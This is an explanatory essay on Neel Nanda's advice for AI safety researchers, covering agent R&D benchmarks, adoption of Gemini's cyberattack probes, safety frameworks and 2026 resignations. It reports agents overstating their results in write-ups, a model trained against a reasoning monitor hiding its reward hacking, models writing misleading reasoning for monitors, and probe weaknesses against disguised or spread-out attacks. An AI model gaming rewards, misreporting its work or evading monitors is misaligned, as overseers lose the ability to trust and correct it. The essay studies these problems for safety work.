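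Agents' success also depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users. Inference code is the kind of large, intricate system Nanda was talking about, so his prediction about senior engineering has held up so far. But the prediction is only 16 months old, and the overall success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Someone who needs three years to become a senior engineer cannot count on agents still being worse at this work by then.

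His view that models are poor at expert work is already out of date for some kinds of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, as measured by public benchmarks. They gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to do the same, and the best of the agents' methods beat the humans'. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

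Agents have done much worse at inventing something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked them to match a recent human invention they had never seen, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments using thousands of dollars of computing, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the agents' write-ups overstated what they had done. The comparison is demanding because Owen and Bye chose a human idea that had worked, and most don't. In the two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

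Nanda's explanation of taste accounts for some of this. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues could train a model for about 30 minutes, see its scores and try again, whereas in open-ended research nobody may know for months whether a question was worth asking. But the agents that Owen and Bye tested also had a score to improve and still fell far short, so inventing a method must take more than quick feedback. Models can also do some planning. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the everyday work of a research group, including planning research projects, and the best two averaged 65%. When one of the group's researchers had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task.

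Nanda's order, coding first and taste later, starts with skills that agents have become good at, so those skills will do less to make an applicant stand out. People still need them to catch an agent's mistakes, and in 2025 he already advised researchers to rewrite their most important experiments by hand if a model had written most of the code. Agents also let a beginner finish small projects faster and find out sooner whether they were good ideas, so it makes sense to start developing taste with the first project, by writing down predictions, instead of leaving it for later.

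Prioritising probably matters more than before. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a study of Anthropic's staff in which agents spent more time waiting for people than working. If a researcher's attention is now the slowest part of the feedback loop, checking each day what to ask next will save more time than a better notebook.

A paper may also become a weaker credential, because when an agent can do the engineering and write a confident account of a poor result, a manager learns less about the applicant from a finished paper. An applicant could compensate by publishing a research log that explains which directions they dropped and why, and by working with people who can confirm that the applicant made the decisions.

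## Getting safety work adopted inside a large AI company

A researcher at a frontier AI company who invents a good safety technique still has to persuade the company to use it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people who think of a large company as one decision-maker with one goal will predict its behaviour badly.

In a company of more than about 1,000 people, nobody can know what everyone else is doing, so leaders delegate. One person might be responsible for a product's speed and another for its reliability, and both are busy and rely on advisers. Fairly junior people settle many questions, while important or disputed ones go up to somebody senior enough to decide. Anyone proposing a safety technique needs to know who could block it and what each of those people is trying to protect.

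### Why useful safety work goes undone

Nanda used to think that a safety team could change very little inside a company. He assumed that if a safety measure made money, somebody would already be working on it, and if it didn't, nobody would allow it. Similarly, he rarely trades shares because he assumes that someone else has already taken any easy profit.

He now thinks this is badly wrong, and says companies are not "efficient markets" internally. In financial markets, many people work full-time to find mistakes in prices. Companies seldom pay anyone to search the whole organisation for neglected opportunities, least of all in safety. People who work in machine learning also tend to fix current problems, because future ones are hard to predict. Nanda thinks this is often reasonable, but some safety problems are subtle and take a long time to fix. A useful measure can therefore go unadopted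 for years even though nobody objects to it.

This gives a safety team plenty to do, but it applies best to measures that take little work and are uncontroversial. If a measure would delay a launch, someone will probably object, and noticing the opportunity won't be enough to get it adopted.

### Four tests for a technique

According to Nanda, the people who decide what goes into a frontier model consider whether a technique solves a problem they care about, whether it has side effects, how much it adds to the cost of running the model, and how hard it is to implement.

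Nanda thinks academics often miss the side effects of safety measures. Suppose users send a model 10 million harmless requests a day, and a monitor for cybercrime has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The monitor will flag 10,000 harmless requests every day. If users also send 1,000 harmful requests a day and the monitor catches 900 of them, a company that blocks every flagged request will be blocking innocent users about 92% of the time.

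To explain how hard a safety technique can be to implement, Nanda used the example of Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified the concept of the bridge inside it. He imagined a "Golden Rule Gemini", with the concept of being ethical amplified instead. This would add very little computation, but engineers would have to insert it into complicated code they had optimised for something else, and every other team using that code would need to check whether the change affected them. Many would resist. A new architecture would be even harder to get adopted, because the people who train the model from scratch would also have to agree.

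A classifier that only reads the text a model produces meets much less resistance, because nobody has to touch the model. However, if the classifier is a large language model, running it on every request is expensive. The other approach has nearly the opposite tradeoff, so a technique that is cheap to run can still be harder for a company to adopt.

### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind has since put an interpretability technique into its products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, 2026) describes training probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The model produces this activity anyway, so a probe requires very little extra computation. It also doesn't affect the model's answers unless it raises an alarm, which makes it easier to accept than Golden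 Rule Gemini, though engineers still need access to the model's internals.

The researchers compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they prompted to classify the same requests. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
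| False alarms, very long harmless requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Misses, short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses, attacks in very long requests | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses, attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses, known tricks for evading safeguards | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses, attacks disguised by another AI model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The researchers cared about side effects, so when they set the alarm threshold, they gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate. Even so, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would mean 70,000 false alarms in the example of 10 million requests. One remedy is to use the probe for clear cases and send doubtful ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in these comparisons was large.

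Long requests caused the most trouble. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole request missed 99% of attacks hidden among hundreds of thousands of words of code, because the harmful part was such a small share of the request. Training on long requests helped but was 22 times as expensive. The researchers instead designed a probe that averages its score over ten word-sized pieces at a time and keeps the highest average, so they could train it on short requests only. An academic who tested probes on short prompts might never have discovered the problem.

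Google used these findings when it deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini. This is good evidence that a safety team can get its research into a product. The researchers acknowledge that the probes still do little against attackers who keep adapting. Test results also can't measure how many real attacks the probes have stopped.

### Routes to influence

Nanda was struck by how much it helps to find techniques that product teams want now and that might also matter for future AI. Those teams will help push for a technique they want, even if their reasons have little to do with safety. Once it is running, engineers can make it cheaper to run, and the safety team can ask for a small addition instead of a whole new system. For instance, a company that already runs probes for cyberattacks might more easily accept one for deception.

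Another of his examples is monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. Customers dislike models that cheat, and the same monitor could later watch for more dangerous behaviour. But a company can ruin the monitor by training the model to produce cleaner-looking reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's results from a small training run in which this happened. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while talk of cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. So the safety team's job continues after a technique is adopted, because a product team that also wants the technique can still use it in a way that defeats its purpose.

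Nanda also recommends bringing finished code, because a busy engineer is more likely to approve a change someone has already written than to build it after being promised that it will work. Researchers can do much of the persuading beforehand by reducing the resources the technique needs and collecting evidence that it works without bad side effects.

Some people gain influence by becoming neutral technical advisers whom decision-makers trust. Nanda says his manager, Rohin Shah, has made DeepMind safer largely in this way. This role takes a lot of time away from research, and advisers must say when a fear is unfounded so that people listen when something is worrying. It also leaves outsiders dependent on what happens in private. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that some of the company's researchers want to be released from agreements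 that stop them from speaking openly.

### Whether technical staff can steer a company

Beth Barnes runs METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. On the podcast, Wiblin recalled her telling him earlier in 2025 that she thought many technical people joined AI companies hoping to influence management decisions, but that doing so takes specialised skills in talking to everyone and building agreement. Machine-learning researchers may lack those skills, and they spend most of their time on research anyway.

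Nanda thought there was some truth in this. He said joining a frontier company because one cares about safety is probably better than nothing, but having a plan is much better. He added that most people who improve safety at DeepMind don't try to steer the company. A few senior people deal with the rest of the company, and the others support them with research and engineering. He named Shah and Anca Dragan as leaders worth supporting. The AGI safety team had set up a small engineering group to speed up its research, and he said a good engineer could help there without knowing much about machine learning.

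This division of labour answers part of Barnes's doubt, but it makes everyone's influence depend on a few senior people and on whether those people's bosses listen to them. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts trying to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. He took his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and drafted a framework that he says nobody evaluated. Google signed the deal, and he left the company. His experience suggests that Barnes is right about decisions as big as a military contract, though deciding whether to install a probe is very different.

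Reorganisations can also weaken a team's influence. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, and that critics fear the team will lose access and independence. If influence comes from being nearby when people make decisions, such a move could reduce it even if nobody loses their job.

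### Safety frameworks as managed crises

People often change policy only after a crisis, when they have to find a solution in a hurry, so Nanda would rather have one ready. He likes safety frameworks because they create what he calls "managed crises". In these frameworks, a company decides in advance what it will do if its models develop dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page describes such a framework, with tests to detect dangerous levels of capability and plans for dealing with them.

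Nanda's example was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached the framework's early warning level for helping with cyberattacks. The model had not reached the level Google considered dangerous, but the warning gave people a reason to develop safeguards before it did. The cyber probes came later, by January 2026. This fits his account, but the warning may not have prompted them.

He also expected risks that still seemed theoretical to become easier to include as evidence accumulated. DeepMind had already added deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses loss of control and the model's alignment at length and includes measures for monitoring the model itself, so he seems to have been right about the direction.

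A framework only helps if the company sticks to it, and a company under pressure can rewrite the rules meant to force it to act. Nanda praised Anthropic's framework alongside DeepMind's, but according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic has since removed a pledge to halt development if it cannot control the risks.

### Safety work that improves capabilities

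Nanda argues that safety work which doesn't improve capabilities at least a bit is probably bad safety work. He is replying to some people in AI safety who criticise research for making models more capable. He says the aim of safety work is to make models do what people want, and customers will pay for that. He makes an exception for work such as testing models for dangerous abilities, which helps in a different way.

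Wiblin objected that if safety work makes a product better, the company will do it anyway. Nanda answered that the company would do it late and in a rush. The usual response to a safety problem is to train the model on more examples of good behaviour. This often works, but he thinks it would fail for deception, and a team facing a launch date won't want to try something less proven. Researchers who start early have time to develop an alternative and show that it works.

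He would therefore ask whether research advances safety more than it advances capabilities in general. This is hard to measure, but imagining what the company would have done without the research helps. A safety researcher who fixes a common complaint that the company's engineers would have fixed six months later gains the company six months and perhaps a better fix. The researcher contributes far more if the engineers would otherwise have trained a deceptive model to look honest.

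Even good safety work can speed up the race between companies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control and helped turn chatbots into a huge business. Nanda says work that advances both a lot might be excellent. Someone who thinks the main danger is the speed of progress will find this view much harder to accept.

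### Choosing a company or working outside

Nanda wants every frontier company to have an excellent safety team, but he thinks many people would achieve little at a company with less interest in safety. He would look for someone who can find their way around an organisation, make their own opportunities, and work happily with people they disagree with on important questions. They also need to think independently. Nanda finds it hard to hold views very different from those of the people around him, and says anyone who is no better at this should probably not join such a company.

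Researchers outside the companies usually have more freedom to choose their work, as Barnes had also told Wiblin, but they may develop something that no company can use. Nanda thinks they should aim to convince a company's safety team, which can then do the remaining work to get it adopted. That team can work directly with the models and knows which evaluations its colleagues trust, including some that are not public. An outsider can still measure false alarms and estimate costs before publishing. Nanda praises METR and Redwood Research for talking to company staff throughout a project, and suggests first approaching a recent recruit, who can pass a promising idea to senior colleagues.

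### The 2026 calls to leave

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were endangering everyone. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important staff who stayed publicly endorsed his view. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team for METR shortly before. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

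Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reports that Google DeepMind also lost Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, who resigned over the pace of AI development and its risks. Engels was the student Nanda had persuaded to drop out of a PhD. Both men left even though they had worked on the Gemini probes and so had done what Nanda recommends by getting a safety technique into a major product.

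In October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, made the general case for leaving in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He grants that insiders have far more information and resources than anyone else, but argues that safety work at the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough. He rejects the argument that a company must win because a rival or China would be worse, since he thinks none of them is ready to safely build the AI they are racing toward. He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who thought the race was inevitable and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

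Someone could accept everything Nanda says about inefficient companies and still agree with Bengio. The best opportunities Nanda describes are ones that nobody opposes, but many people at a company with competitors will oppose slowing down. The probes are evidence that insiders can make a model safer, but they are almost no evidence about whether insiders can persuade a company not to build the next model.

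If DeepMind's safety researchers all resigned, Google would probably keep releasing models, but with worse safeguards. The letter makes more sense as an attempt to get many people to leave together, including those who make models more capable. Bengio and Nanda both have an interest in whether researchers leave, since Bengio is recruiting for LawZero, his safety nonprofit, and Nanda recruits for DeepMind.

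By late November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' strongest models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen sources cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Some believed the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. If the companies' accounts are accurate, insiders can sometimes win a delay.

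The sources also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for human monitors. This is a serious problem for Nanda's hope of managed crises, which depends on tests revealing the danger early. It also makes research on models' internals more valuable, since a probe doesn't rely on what a model writes. If companies keep their best models for internal use, as some staff have proposed, safety teams will need to shift time from watching customers to watching the company's own AI agents.

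Nanda's warning about absorbing colleagues' views also applies at safety-minded companies. Before starting a job at one, a person could write down what would make them leave, such as the company dropping a particular safeguard, and give the list to a friend who works elsewhere.
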